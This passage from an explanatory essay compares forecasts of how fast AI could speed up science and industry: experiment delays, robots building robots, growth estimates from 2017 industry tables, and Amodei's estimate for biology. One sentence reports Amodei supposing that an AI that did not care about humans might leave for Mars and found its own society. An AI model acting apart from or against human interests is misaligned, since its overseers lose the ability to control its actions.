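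Transformer found that both sides mostly accept that some experiments will have to run one after another, even after AI can learn anything. Finding out which medicines slow ageing, for example, might take 60 years. The two sides disagree about how soon the world would start to change after AI automates its own research. One expects this within months, while the other expects it to take five years, 20 years or longer.

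### Factories that build factories

AI could also change the physical world by building more of what people already know how to make. The Forethought analysis *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how this might follow a software explosion.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in physical output to start with AI telling human workers what to do. The best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as the average, and AI might bring most people close to the best. It could also make companies more efficient, and people who lost office jobs could do physical work. They think these changes together might raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

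Robots would then take over the work, including building more robots. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could double about once a year with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour. The final stage is nanotechnology, because small machines can build copies of themselves faster than large ones. As a rough guide to the fastest possible doubling, Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies, which take days to double in number, and rats, which take about six weeks.

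Giving workers better instructions takes few new experiments, and so does making more copies of an existing robot. Experiments matter more when the robots have to improve. Davidson and Hadshar use data on how costs have fallen in other industries as production grew. They conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Suppose the time it takes the number of robots to double halves after every three doublings, as in the economy as a whole. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years, instead of after nine years at a constant pace. The next doubling would take only a month and a half, and a 1,000-hour endurance test would take up about 90 per cent of that time.

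The cost data come from human industries, so they already include the time engineers spent on failed prototypes. In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, one reader suggested that a superintelligence would cut costs with less production because it would learn more from each robot. If it learned ten times as much, the effect would equal about 3.3 extra doublings of production. In the example, the first doubling would then take five and a half months instead of a year. Greater sample efficiency would therefore make growth much faster from the start, but the growth rate would still double only once every three doublings.

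Other readers thought the whole estimate was too slow. One suspected that a superintelligence would need only one laboratory and a few days to develop nanotechnology, in which case it could skip the large robots. This assumes it could succeed with very few of the tests that nanotechnology seems to need.

Others thought it too fast, because factories need energy and raw materials. The post *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* explains the energy limit. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day needs ten days to replace the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on solar panels can't grow faster than its panels can supply the energy for new ones. If each panel needed a year to replace that energy, the economy couldn't double in less than about eight months, even if everything else were free. A reader pointed out that duckweed, a small water plant, can double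 in a day or two on sunlight, so physics allows much faster growth. But a panel that good would be a new technology that somebody would have to develop and test.

### Growth with today's technology

Binder gets about the same doubling time by a different method, and he assumes no new technology or research. He starts from US government tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He works out how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it could and machines did all the work. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. If owners reinvested only half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

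Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few suitable robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Unlike software, robots can't be copied instantly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) studies similar limits on making them, including the time it takes to build factories and the supply of parts.

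Binder's calculation casts doubt on the first premise of the argument about experiments, that a takeoff needs new physical technology. An economy that made 100 times as much steel, power and machinery would have changed the world, even if its factories used only 2017 technology. But the tables record only what working factories buy, so they leave out the time engineers spent getting those factories to work. A fully automated factory would have problems that factories with human workers never had, and finding them would take trials.

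In reply to one version of this worry, Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. He thinks this shows that machines can already do skilled physical work if something intelligent controls them. The example supports his claim about the arms, but it is weaker evidence about a whole economy of them, which nobody has tried to run.

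### Amodei's estimate for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei tries to estimate how far experiments limit one science. He rejects both the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that intelligence can't simply replace: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on animals.

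Amodei bases his estimate for biology on the field's most important discoveries, which are mostly new tools and techniques. He thinks biologists make about one a year, and that these account for more than half of all progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

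He is very sceptical that AI could make 100 years of progress in a single year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which is much the same rate. These views are consistent if experiments impose a delay rather than a maximum rate. An AI could run a thousand research projects in parallel, but if each needs several experiments in sequence, none will finish in the first year.

Clinical trials fit this pattern. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get through development and testing in about a year, and expects each treatment to need "a few tries". Five tries in a row would take five years, whether companies were developing one drug or a thousand. Finding out whether a treatment for ageing worked could take much longer. Amodei thinks medicine might double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but says people might not yet know it had succeeded.

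The tenfold figure is a guess based on his experience as a biologist. His evidence from CRISPR also has a weakness, because missed opportunities are easy to recognise afterwards. Scientists in the 1980s had many other curious facts about bacteria that led nowhere, and an AI would have had to tell CRISPR apart from those.

Amodei has held much the same view since. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word. In an interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, he doubted that a godlike machine would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses, because "at some level, you just have to try things". A commenter quotes the interview under the LessWrong forum post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* (2026).

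Later in the interview, Amodei said an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go off to Mars, build automated factories and start its own society. He thinks there is a limit to how fast human society can be improved humanely. His forecast of five to ten years therefore includes delays from obeying the law and protecting patients, and doesn't apply to an AI that would do neither.

The LessWrong post mainly criticizes him for underestimating what a mind far beyond human genius could do. Its author thinks such a mind might develop advanced nanotechnology in much less than a couple of decades by getting around limits that look fundamental to people. Commenters added that human ability varies a great deal even though every brain runs on about 20 watts, so the limit on ability is probably far above the human level. One argued that the laws of physics fit on a postcard, so experiments mainly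 save computing, but another replied that you can't work out what a dog is from those laws alone.

Amodei anticipated part of this objection in a footnote, where he says that AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will then limit progress. His critics make a good case that he may have set the ceiling on intelligence too low. But they don't estimate how many experiments the smarter AI would need, so they can't show that his time scale is too long.

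### Comparing the forecasts

Most of these forecasts barely address how hard any particular technology is to develop, a gap Epoch AI complained about in July 2026. Epoch AI splits Ajeya Cotra's forecast of spacecraft and nanotechnology within "a year or two" into two claims. It thinks AI would quite plausibly become far better than human experts soon after automating AI research. But it doesn't know whether enough of these AI experts could build such things that quickly, because that assumes a shortage of good workers is the main constraint on technology.

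| Forecaster | Main limit assumed | Speed-up or slowdown | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Data for learning | Software explosion takes at most about twice as long | Most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion |
| Reed, in Transformer | Unrecorded know-how and missing studies | No figure | Takeoff several years longer |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Time for workers and robots to build more robots | Output up tenfold, then faster and faster doublings | A few years for the tenfold rise; doublings of about a year at first, perhaps days or weeks eventually |
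| Binder | Time to build machines with existing technology | Output doubles yearly instead of every few decades | Several years for the first doubling of total production |
| Amodei | Experiment time, data, complexity, human rules and physical laws | At least ten times as many major discoveries in biology | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 |
| Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI | Number of capable workers, on Epoch AI's reading | "Radically faster" invention, no figure | A year or two |

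Some of these time scales are compatible. Forethought could be right that AI learns most existing jobs within a year, and Amodei could also be right that curing most diseases takes five to ten years. Cotra's forecast is the hardest to reconcile with Amodei's because it requires new physical technology within a year or two. It could still come true if nanotechnology could be tested much faster than medicines.

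None of these forecasters cites a survey of experts on how much experiments would slow an AI takeoff. Surveys of AI researchers are more often about when AI will match people at various tasks. A useful survey on this question would have respondents estimate how many rounds of testing a specific technology needs, how long each round takes and which rounds could run at the same time. The respondents would need to include people who test alloys or run animal trials, because AI researchers have no special knowledge of how long those tests take.
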